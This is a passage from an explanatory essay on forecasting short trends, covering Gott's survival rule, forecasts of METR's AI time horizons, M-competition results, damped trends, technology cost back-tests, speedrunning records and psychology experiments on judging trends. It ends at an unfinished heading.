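1. There was nothing special about the time of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall anywhere in the wall's total lifetime.
2. There was therefore a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of that lifetime, after the first quarter and before the last.
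3. At the end of the first quarter, the remaining time is three times the age. At the start of the last quarter, it is a third of the age.
4. The wall therefore had a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The same reasoning gives the chance that something will last for at least another *s* months, if it has already lasted for *a*:

chance = *a* / (*a* + *s*)

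A six-month trend has a 50% chance of lasting another six months, a 33% chance of lasting another 12, and a 20% chance of lasting another 24. The 95% interval for its remaining life runs from less than five days to more than 19 years.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, applies the rule to AI. He dates the rapid improvement of AI models to 2019, seven years before the essay, and gets a 22% chance that it will end within two years. He would rather understand what drives a trend, and offers the rule for cases where we don't. He argues that anyone who expects an earlier end should explain why. He writes that a process will "on average" last as long again as it already has. This is true of the median, but the mean under this formula is infinite because a few trends last an extremely long time.

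In the invented race, the follower needs the trend to last another 6.9 months to draw level, and under the rule, the chance of that is 47%. If the gap froze when the trend ended, and we ignored the random monthly movements, 47% would also be the follower's chance of ever catching up. The random-walk model gave the follower a 91% chance of being ahead after two years, but that figure depends on the assumption that the drift never changes.

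The rule depends heavily on the assumption that we are looking at a random moment, and in technology races we usually aren't. Suppose journalists write about every trend as soon as it is six months old, and 90% of the trends that reach that age end within the next three months. The age at which we hear about a trend would then reflect journalists' habits, and the rule would give the trend a 67% chance of surviving those three months when the real chance is 10%.

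Knowledge about typical lifetimes should also override the rule. Gott's reasoning gives a dog an even chance of reaching twice its present age. To illustrate the problem, the physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet Gott that a group of dogs over ten years old would not reach twice their ages, but Gott declined.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. If the AI trend began in 2019, it has about a 78% chance of lasting another two years. But progress sped up around September 2024, with the first reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. In late 2026, the chance of this faster pace lasting another two years would be only about 50%. In the invented race, the six months may only be the period for which the companies published figures.

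I would treat the rule as a starting point for trends that nobody understands and nobody selected.

### Calling the slowdown too early

Every trend ends eventually, but a short data series is no more reliable for estimating when a trend will slow than for estimating when two trends will cross.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers found that the best models of early 2025 had horizons of about 50 minutes, and that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

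*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. The best models then had horizons of up to about two hours, which would make the ceiling roughly four hours.

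The sigmoid had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential curve, 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, being wrong by a factor of two about GPT-2, which could manage only tasks of a few seconds, makes almost no difference, so the few most recent models largely determined the sigmoid's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and described continued exponential growth as plausible.

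They also had a reason to expect a slowdown. In a second model, capability is the product of two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to reach its own in June 2026. Growth would then level off unless there was another breakthrough. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026, so nobody could have told the two apart in February.

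New data conflicted with the simple sigmoid almost immediately. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February, the date on the sigmoid paper. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, but even the bottom of the interval was above the sigmoid's implied ceiling.

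In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The levelling-off that the two-part model had projected for the summer did not appear in these results either.

The original exponential also gave too low an estimate. Doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in March 2025 gives about six hours by November 2026, less than a quarter of the 27 hours that METR found. Extending the six years of steady growth was more accurate than using the sigmoid, but it still missed the speed-up.

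In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, because the best measured horizon had risen from about five hours to 12 in a single release. The November figure is close to her original forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks. She may have overreacted in March to one noisy measurement.

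A forecast of a slowdown can fail even when it names a sensible mechanism. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that horizons were growing tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies would by then be using so much of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that they could no longer increase the amount so quickly. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, though the slowdown may yet come in 2027.

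Alexander's essay lists similar mistakes outside AI. The United Nations and official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted, respectively, that falling birth rates would level off and that the growth of solar power would stall. He picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts go wrong. He also includes a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour for decades.

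### How many curves fit

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, forecast the later data, and repeated this with longer and longer early periods. The main test was forecast error over the six months after each early period, rather than fit to past data.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fit almost as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Some of those curves give very different forecasts, and one of the eight candidates, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

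Two of the eight, the pair of lines and a line with a possible bend, could also have shown progress slowing down. But none of the eight levels off towards a ceiling, so Epoch AI did not test a sigmoid. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, a single straight line fitted best. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI had dated the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's measure. Even with years of data, the date of a past change was uncertain by about six months.

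The choice of scale adds to the uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family could move quickly through the lower range of METR's chart without any unusual improvement in ability.

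Measurement errors at least affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they double.

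Progress can be exponential on tasks with checkable answers and much slower on work that calls for judgement, so a stable doubling time on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

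In the summer of 2026, a normal pause could easily have looked like a plateau. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, no model had beaten the score of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set in June, so three months of data would have shown no growth at the frontier. The long-run trend had risen to about 165 by then, but its 90% prediction interval for the next record still extended down to about 162.

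## How trend forecasts have scored in competitions and back-tests

Researchers have tested how often extending a trend helps by forecasting many thousands of series for which they already had the later values. This is more systematic than judging from a few well-known failures. Using the recent trend usually improved the forecasts, and gradually reducing it over the forecast period often improved them further.

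### How a forecasting competition works

The organisers of a forecasting competition collect many time series, hide the last part of each, and ask entrants to forecast it. *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) compares such competitions to experiments in the hard sciences. The best-known are the M-competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first, published in 1982, had 1,001 series. M3 had 3,003 in 2000, and M4 had 100,000 in 2018. Most of the series are yearly, quarterly or monthly records from business, finance, economics and demography.

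Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set out M4's two main error measures. The symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the actual value:

sMAPE = average of 100 × |actual − forecast| / ((actual + forecast) / 2)

The scaled error, or MASE, divides the misses by how much the series used to change:

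MASE = average |actual − forecast| / average past change

For yearly data, the past change is from one year to the next, and for monthly data it is from the same month a year earlier. If a company forecasts yearly sales of 110 and sells 100, its sMAPE is 9.5%. If its sales had typically changed by 5 a year, its MASE is 2. Castle and colleagues point out that sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high. A forecast of 90 would miss by the same amount but have an sMAPE of 10.5%.

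Entrants also have to beat a "no change" forecast, which repeats the last value, usually after adjusting for the seasons. This comparison is needed because an error of 10% might be excellent for a volatile series and terrible for one that barely moves. In the invented race, a no-change forecast would keep the follower at half the leader's revenue forever.

### Simple methods and combinations

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods were at least as accurate as ARIMA models, which are more sophisticated and relate each value to earlier values and random shocks. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that even the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast was more accurate than ARIMA. Some statisticians said such results were impossible, and their criticism prompted the contests that followed, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition*.

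*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) reports how old and new methods scored on data from several competitions, where a lower score is better.

| Method | M3 sMAPE | M4 sMAPE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.6 | 14.7 | 1.70 |
| No change, seasonally adjusted | 15.8 | 13.5 | 1.44 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.41 |
| Theta | 13.1 | 12.4 | 1.30 |
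| ETS | 13.3 | 12.8 | 1.27 |
| ARIMA | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.24 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 13.1 | 12.3 | 1.22 |
| FFORMA | 12.6 | 11.8 | 1.17 |

Exponential smoothing averages the past values, with less weight on older ones. Its simplest form then forecasts a flat line at that average, adjusted for the seasons. Theta, which won M3, gives that line half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole series. Theta's sMAPE was about 6% lower than that of the flat forecast in M3 and 3% lower in M4, which is a rough measure of how much adding half the trend improves the forecasts.

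ETS is a program that chooses among several forms of exponential smoothing, with and without trends. When the statistician Rob Hyndman recalculated the M3 scores, ETS had an error of 13.07 and ARIMA had 13.57. Averaging their forecasts reduced the error to 12.77, almost the same as Theta's 12.76.

Averaging helps because different methods make different mistakes, and the forecaster rarely knows which method will suit a given series. Makridakis and colleagues cite a finding that identifying the best method for each series beforehand could improve accuracy by up to 30% over using the best single method on all of them.

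In M4, some complex methods finally did well. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. His sMAPE was 9.4% lower than that of the organisers' main benchmark, which averaged three simple forms of exponential smoothing. FFORMA, which used machine learning to weight eight methods, came second. But according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the organisers' benchmark, and only one beat the no-change forecast. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 combined mostly statistical methods.

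Makridakis and colleagues suggest that even a few hundred values are too few to build a complicated model for one series. Machine learning has done better with large collections of similar series, such as Amazon's product sales. A forecaster with seven monthly values from a single race has little reason to use a complicated model.

The competition data also show that prediction intervals can be too narrow. When Makridakis and colleagues applied ETS and ARIMA to the M1 and M3 data, the 95% intervals contained as few as 76.8% of the actual values. FFORMA's intervals contained 94.5% on average.

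### Letting the trend fade

In the 1980s Everette Gardner worked for the US Navy, where forecasts of demand for repair parts were often too high. Gardner recalls that this usually led to excess stocks, and that he and the statistician Eddie McKenzie developed a new way to extrapolate trends in response. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, observed that most methods assumed a trend would continue unabated however far ahead the forecast went. Their damped trend shrinks the expected change in every period:

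forecast for *h* periods ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × trend

The level is the smoothed current value, and φ (phi) is the damping factor, usually between 0 and 1. If φ is 1, the trend continues without damping, and if φ is 0, the forecast is flat.

Suppose sales are rising by 10 a period and the damping factor is 0.8. The forecast rises by 8 in the first period, 6.4 in the second and 5.12 in the third. The increases keep shrinking, and their total approaches 10 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 40.

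| Periods ahead | Damped trend adds | Undamped trend adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 50 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 100 |
| 20 | 39.5 | 200 |

Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret the damping factor as a measure of the trend's persistence. For example, if a trend of 10 a period has an 80% chance of surviving each period and stops for good when it ends, the expected total increase is 40, the same as with a damping factor of 0.8. A forecaster who thinks the trend might end at any time therefore has a reason to use damping, even without believing that the trend will fade smoothly.

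Gardner and McKenzie found that damped trends forecast the 1,001 series from the first M-competition more accurately than linear trends, particularly at long horizons. Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, concluded that it was still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) attributes part of this success to the method's flexibility. Fitting it to data usually produces one of its special cases, which include simpler forms of exponential smoothing.

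Six monthly changes are too few to estimate a damping factor, so in the invented race the forecaster would have to borrow one from other series. The choice makes a large difference:

| Forecast for the invented race | Follower draws level | Follower's revenue after 24 months, as a multiple of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Never | 0.5 |
| Damping factor 0.8 | Never | 0.74 |
| Damping factor 0.9 | 14 months | 1.1 |
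| Half the drift, undamped | 14 months | 1.7 |
| Damping factor 0.95 | 9 months | 1.9 |
| Full drift | 6.9 months | 5.5 |

If the damping factor is below about 0.87, the follower never catches up. A factor of 0.8 a month leaves only 7% of the trend after a year, while a factor of 0.8 a year leaves 80%, so a forecaster who applies a factor from yearly data to monthly data will make the trend fade far too fast.

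### When damping helps and when it hurts

Damping can improve a forecast even when the true drift never changes, because the forecaster has only an estimate of that drift. The simplest case to work out is halving the estimate, as Theta does with its slope:

1. With *m* past changes and monthly noise *K*, the full estimate has an average squared error of *K*²/*m*.
2. Halving the estimate halves its random error, which cuts the squared error to a quarter, or *K*²/(4*m*).
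3. Halving also makes the estimate too small by half the true drift, μ/2 on average, which adds μ²/4 to the squared error.
4. The halved estimate is therefore more accurate on average when μ² is less than 3*K*²/*m*.

In the invented race, halving the observed closing rate helps if the true rate is below about 0.071 a month. The observed rate was 0.10, but the true rate may well be below that cut-off because of regression to the mean. If the true rate is 0.10 and stays there, halving makes the two-year forecast of the log gap too high by 1.2 on average.

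Damping harms forecasts most when a strong trend continues for decades. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013. A forecaster who knew that rate in 1980 but applied a damping factor of 0.8 a year would have predicted a total fall of no more than about a third, whereas the cost actually fell by more than 95%.

Castle and colleagues, whose entry did well in M4, put "dampen trends" first among their principles for economic forecasting. Their reasons include constant small shocks and occasional large breaks, such as financial crises and policy changes. A technology whose costs fall steadily for decades may have fewer such breaks than an economic series.

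### How short is too short

A forecasting method needs more observations than it has quantities to estimate, and how many more depends on the noise. A drift and a noise level are two quantities, and a monthly seasonal pattern adds 11. Seven monthly values can't separate growth from a seasonal upswing. The seasonal pattern cancels out of the log gap if both rivals have the same busy months.

The shortest yearly, quarterly and monthly series in M4 had 13, 16 and 42 values. Entrants had to forecast six years, eight quarters and 18 months ahead, so the horizon was never more than half the length of the data. The invented race requires a forecast four times as long as its data, so the M4 scores come from much easier forecasts.

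Farmer and Lafond tested much shorter records, using windows of at least four past changes. They needed four because they measured forecast errors relative to the estimated noise. With only three changes, the expected squared error on that scale is infinite, because the noise estimate can by chance be almost zero.

### Back-tests on 53 technologies

A back-test is like a forecasting competition, except that the researcher makes forecasts as if from a past date. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond took six consecutive years of costs and estimated the drift from the five yearly changes. They forecast the cost in every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead, then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated this. They made 6,391 forecasts in total. The longest forecasts had the same ratio of horizon to data as the two-year forecast in the invented race.

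The forecast errors grew with the horizon roughly as the random-walk model predicts. The simplest version of the model underestimated the squared errors by about half, but a version in which each year's shock also affects the next year matched them well at nearly all horizons.

If a technology's log cost falls by 0.10 a year, with yearly noise of the same size, the corrected model gives a one-year forecast a standard error of about 0.11, slightly more than the expected fall. Over 20 years, the expected fall is 2.0, which would leave the cost at about 14% of its starting level. The standard error is then about 1.3, or a factor of 3.7 either way, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall, but the size of the fall is much less certain.

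Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts made from windows of four, eight, 12 and 16 changes, and the errors fell with each increase. Under their corrected model, a 20-year forecast from four changes has about two and a half times the error variance of one from 16. Shorter windows might have produced better forecasts if the drift had changed often, because the older data would have been misleading. Some trends did break, but not often enough or by enough to make the older data useless.

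The forecasts showed no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, but few series were long enough to test this.

These results are more favourable to full trends than the M-competitions were, and the halving rule may be one reason. With five changes and yearly noise of 0.10, halving the estimated drift helps only if the true drift is below about 0.077, so the full estimate works better for a technology that improves by 0.10 a year. Many economic series have weaker trends relative to their noise, so halving is more likely to help them.

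The choice of technologies also improved the forecasts' scores. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount over their whole records. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have used later data to exclude such technologies, so the back-test shows how well extrapolation works for technologies that turned out to improve.

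### Expert forecasts against simple models

Asking experts is the most widely used way to forecast technology, according to Farmer and Lafond. Experts know things that a cost series does not contain, such as plans for a new factory, but they can copy one another or have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

*Forecasting Technological Progress*, a 2025 survey by Lafond, brings together a decade of work at Oxford on time-series models of technological performance. It cites a 2021 paper by Jing Meng and colleagues, which found that simple models forecast energy technology costs better than experts did.

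But a trend that works for costs may fail for quantities. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In late 2026 solar's share of energy is still far below 20%. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and that their extrapolation lacked good error estimates.

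### Speedrunning records

Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and a public website keeps their records. Games with many records make a good test of forecasting, because everyone in a category follows the same rules and the records cover the category's whole history. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) used 25 categories with 1,731 world records between them.

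Improvements followed a power law, in which each doubling of the number of past records reduced the typical improvement by a roughly constant factor. Erdil and Sevilla used this pattern to predict how much the next record would improve on the last. One version of their model pooled the early records from all 25 categories, while another used only the history of the category being forecast. They compared both with a forecast of no improvement and with a moving average of recent improvements.

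The table gives each method's average error, with extra weight on large misses. Each row uses a different set of records, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test begins after | No improvement | All categories | Own category only | Recent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 records | 3.55% | 3.29% | 3.54% | 3.79% |
| 10 records | 3.33% | 3.20% | 3.22% | 3.32% |
| 30 records | 1.36% | 1.27% | 1.25% | 1.28% |

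When the test began after three records, the moving average did worse than predicting no improvement, even though Erdil and Sevilla had chosen its settings with hindsight. Early improvements were large and soon shrank, so an average of recent ones was often too high. A category's own history also helped little at first. The pooled model did best, although it used only the first three records in each category, while the other methods could use every record before the one they were predicting. By 30 records, the advantage of pooling had disappeared.

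This is evidence for using a reference class when the data series for a technology race is short. Other races can indicate how quickly gains usually shrink long before the race itself has enough data to show it.

Erdil and Sevilla also forecast the records eight weeks ahead, which meant predicting both when new records would come and how large the improvements would be. Each forecast used the 15 to 45 records already set in its category. The average error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was fairly easy to beat, because a record can only improve and every category had at least 50 records.

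The model did not account for sudden speed-ups, which occurred in some categories. Few of the 25 categories had one, so Erdil and Sevilla had too little data to test a model that included them. They also applied their approach to 435 machine-learning benchmarks and again beat the no-improvement forecast. But no benchmark had more than 14 successive best results, and they couldn't tell whether the gains were shrinking by a power law or exponentially.

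### From single series to races between rivals

All these tests score forecasts of a single series, such as a company's sales, the cost of a technology or a world record. A forecast of a race depends on two competitors, who may respond to each other. Nobody can check Farmer and Lafond's solar comparison against what happened, because the rival technology was hypothetical.

The M4 data can't easily fill this gap. The organisers removed the names of the series and didn't reveal their dates, so nobody could pair two competitors' sales from the same months. Castle and colleagues note that these omissions rule out methods that use several series together.

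A small average error also doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will pick the right leader. If the forecast log gap is −0.05 and the outcome is 0.05, the error is no larger than an ordinary monthly movement in the invented race, but the forecaster has picked the wrong company. A forecaster who predicts −2.0 when the outcome is −1.0 picks the right company despite an error ten times as large.

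## How people read short trends in experiments

People often judge a trend by eye, without fitting a model. Researchers test how well they do this by showing them series whose true behaviour is known and comparing their forecasts with the best possible ones. These experiments have found that people put too much weight on the latest value of a fluctuating series but expect too little further growth from one that is clearly rising fast.

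### Confidence in small samples

In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked psychologists at professional meetings to imagine an experiment on 20 people that had produced a statistically significant result, with a test score of 2.23. The psychologists then estimated the chance that a repeat with ten new people would also be significant on its own. Their median estimate was 85%.

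If the true effect is as large as the first estimate, the real chance that a sample half the size will be significant on its own is just under a half. Halving the sample divides the expected z-score by √2, giving 1.58, slightly below the 1.64 that a one-sided test requires. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it came from. In the invented race, if the true drift is 0.10, the next three months alone have only about an even chance of showing a significant narrowing.

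People also allow too little for noise when they give a range. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students series that differed in trend and randomness. The students' confidence intervals depended heavily on the trend but too little on the randomness.

### Overreaction to the latest value

In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2023), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues had people forecast random series that differed in persistence, the share of an unusual value that carries over, on average, into the next period. If a series averages zero, has a persistence of 0.6 and now stands at 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next period and 18 for the one after. The latest value doesn't help predict the next one when persistence is 0, but it is the best forecast when persistence is 1, because the series is then a random walk.

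The main experiment had 207 online participants, according to a 2021 draft of the paper. Each saw 40 past values of one series, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, with a new value appearing every round. To measure overreaction, the researchers calculated how much people's forecasts rose when the latest value was one unit higher. This is the persistence the forecasts imply, and people are overreacting if it is higher than the series' true persistence.

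| True persistence | Implied by forecasts | Best forecast after a value of 50 | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 10 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 20 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 30 | 43 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 40 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 50 |

People overreacted most when the latest value meant least, and were about right for a random walk.

Participants also overreacted more at longer horizons, in further experiments that asked for forecasts five and ten periods ahead. At a true persistence of 0.6, only 8% of an unusual value remains after five periods. Someone who mistook the persistence for 0.85 would expect 44% to remain, and participants gave the latest value even more weight than that. Afrouzi and colleagues therefore argue that people both misjudge persistence and treat the latest value as a sign of where the series will settle in the long run.

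Two small changes to the task support this explanation. In one version, the screen showed a red line at the long-run average. In another, participants had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. Each change removed about two-thirds or more of the overreaction in next-period forecasts.

Telling people how the series works seems to help less. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, gave 124 students in Osaka the exact formula, including the persistence. When the true persistence was 0 and the students saw only past values, their forecasts for successive periods still implied a persistence of 0.64, and 29 of the 30 students in that group overestimated the persistence.

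Groups can underreact even when their members overreact. In another part of the experiment, each student also received a private, noisy estimate of the current value. Individuals again overreacted, but the median forecast moved too little. Given the noise, each student should have put half the weight on their own estimate. Together, however, the 31 independent estimates would have revealed the value almost exactly, so the group's forecast should have moved nearly all the way to it. If observers of a race each know something different, their average opinion may also be slow to change.

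### Underestimating a clear trend

When a series rises steadily, people often forecast values below the trend line. Psychologists call this trend damping, and some statistical methods deliberately make trends fade in a similar way. The traditional explanation is that people start from the last point and don't adjust far enough for the slope.

*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested that explanation, under which people would underestimate every slope. One experiment used data from 243 of 299 British participants, excluding those who gave extreme answers. Each person saw 20 graphs of a company's sales, with 50 points scattered around a straight line, and forecast the next eight. Half of the graphs were noisier. One group saw mostly shallow slopes and the other mostly steep ones, but two slopes appeared in both sets. The table gives some of the results for the noisier graphs, with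 slopes in pixels per period.

| True slope | Set | Average slope of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Shallow | 1.20 |
| 3.8 | Shallow | 3.15 |
| 3.8 | Steep | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | Steep | 4.89 |

People flattened the steepest slope by about a fifth, but they doubled the shallowest one, which the traditional explanation can't account for. Their forecasts for the same slope also depended on which other graphs they had seen. The noise doesn't justify adjustments this large, because a line fitted to 50 such points has a standard error of only about 0.1.

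To test whether people were just averaging the graphs in the experiment, Harvey and Reimers showed each person in a new sample a single series. People still underestimated straight and accelerating trends. They slightly overestimated a trend that was already levelling off, though this result was not significant when the analysis included the most extreme answers.

Harvey and Reimers conclude that people forecast using an idea of normal growth that they learned from experience. They cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, who asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. Both groups forecast too little growth, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, were much closer. Expecting a steep trend to fade is often sensible outside the laboratory, but it reduced accuracy in the experiments because the trends there never faded.

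### Exponential growth

People can vastly underestimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in an experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, a follow-up to that work, reports that people's answers were consistent with continuing the series at a constant growth rate, typically less than a fifth of the true one. A quantity that doubles every period grows 32-fold in five periods, but someone who perceived a fifth of its growth rate would expect it only to double. Seeing a longer series did not improve people's forecasts.

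Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers the classic experiment flawed, though scientists increasingly cited it during the Covid-19 pandemic. But studies with other designs have found errors in the same direction. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 estimated case numbers for the previous five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 46%, guessing too many cases for the first three days and too few for the last two.

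The size of the error depends on how people see the growth:

- A logarithmic scale reduced it in the study by Ciccione and colleagues.
- Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found it much smaller when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its percentage rate.
- Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reduced it considerably by showing a decreasing series instead of an increasing one.

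These findings suggest that people could forecast the same race differently depending on how it is described. In the invented race, the follower gains about 10% a month on the leader, so its revenue as a share of the leader's doubles every seven months. The ratio of the leader's revenue to the follower's has fallen from 3.6 to 2. All three statements describe the same trend, but people would probably expect less change after hearing the first than after hearing either of the others.

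### Which error fits a race

The two main sets of experiments differ from each other, and from the invented race, in several ways.

| | Afrouzi and colleagues | Harvey and Reimers | Invented race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past values | 40 at first | 50 | 7 |
| True pattern | No trend | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
| Noise | Carries over to varying degrees | Affects one value only | Carries over fully |
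| Longest horizon | 10 periods | 8 periods | 24 months |
| Horizon relative to data | A quarter | About a sixth | Four times |
| Display | Graph | Graph | Graph or monthly figures |

The two errors are compatible, because in both sets of experiments people's forecasts differed less from one series to another than they should have. As the true persistence rose from 0 to 1, the persistence implied by people's forecasts rose only from 0.45 to 0.99. In the noisy graphs, the true slopes ranged from 0.6 to 6.2, but the forecast slopes ranged only from about 1.2 to 4.9. People may be blending what they see with what they expect of a typical series, which would lead them to give too much weight to a passing fluctuation and too little to a lasting steep trend. None of these studies tested both errors on the same series, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

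Stock analysts make both errors when forecasting real companies. Afrouzi and colleagues found that, for most firms, analysts underreacted to new information when forecasting next-quarter sales. They also cite research in which analysts overreacted when forecasting long-term earnings growth. They warn that these forecasts are harder to interpret than experimental data because nobody knows exactly what information the analysts had.

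In a race, the likely error depends on whether people look at the gap itself or at its monthly changes. The invented gap is a random walk with drift, and people forecast random walks well. Its monthly changes have a persistence of 0 around the drift, the level at which people overreacted most. Suppose the gap closes by 0.20 this month instead of the usual 0.10. Someone who expects 0.45 of the surprise to persist would predict that the gap will close by 0.145 next month. Extending that rate over two years would add about 1.1 to their forecast of the change in the log gap, which is more than today's entire gap.

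Someone who looks at a steep line on a chart may instead underestimate its slope. If they reduced the drift by a fifth, as people did with the steepest noisy graphs, they would predict a crossing in just under nine months rather than 6.9, and the follower's revenue after two years at 3.4 times the leader's rather than 5.5. A lower estimate is easier to justify here than in the experiment, because the standard error of the drift is about 40% of the estimated drift.

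The closest match to a long forecast based on last month's growth is therefore the low-persistence series at a long horizon. The match is loose, because participants had at least 40 values of a stable series with no drift and never had to forecast further ahead than a quarter of the length of their data. The experiments can suggest which error to look for in a race, but not how large it will be. They are also of little use for judging crossing dates calculated from a fitted line, because people's instincts to overreact to the last month or flatten the trend don't affect the calculation.

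### What laboratory series lack

The data series in these experiments did not come from rivals who could cut prices or copy a product. Evans, Hommes and colleagues came closer to a strategic setting by running laboratory markets in which participants' forecasts influenced prices. Markets with only short-horizon forecasters departed substantially from rational expectations for long periods, but those with even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters converged. Forecasts can also affect a technology race by influencing investors.

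Participants also had no news to follow apart from the new values, but even a label could affect their forecasts. When Harvey and Reimers called the same kinds of series profits instead of losses, people forecast higher values. They may have been optimistic or expected managers to act against a bad trend, but the results don't show which.

The stakes were small, with Afrouzi and colleagues paying their online participants about $5 on average. Payment may not matter much for trend damping, because Harvey and Reimers found effects of broadly similar size with and without a reward for accuracy. But no participant had a job or an investment that depended on the outcome.

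### Training people to forecast real events

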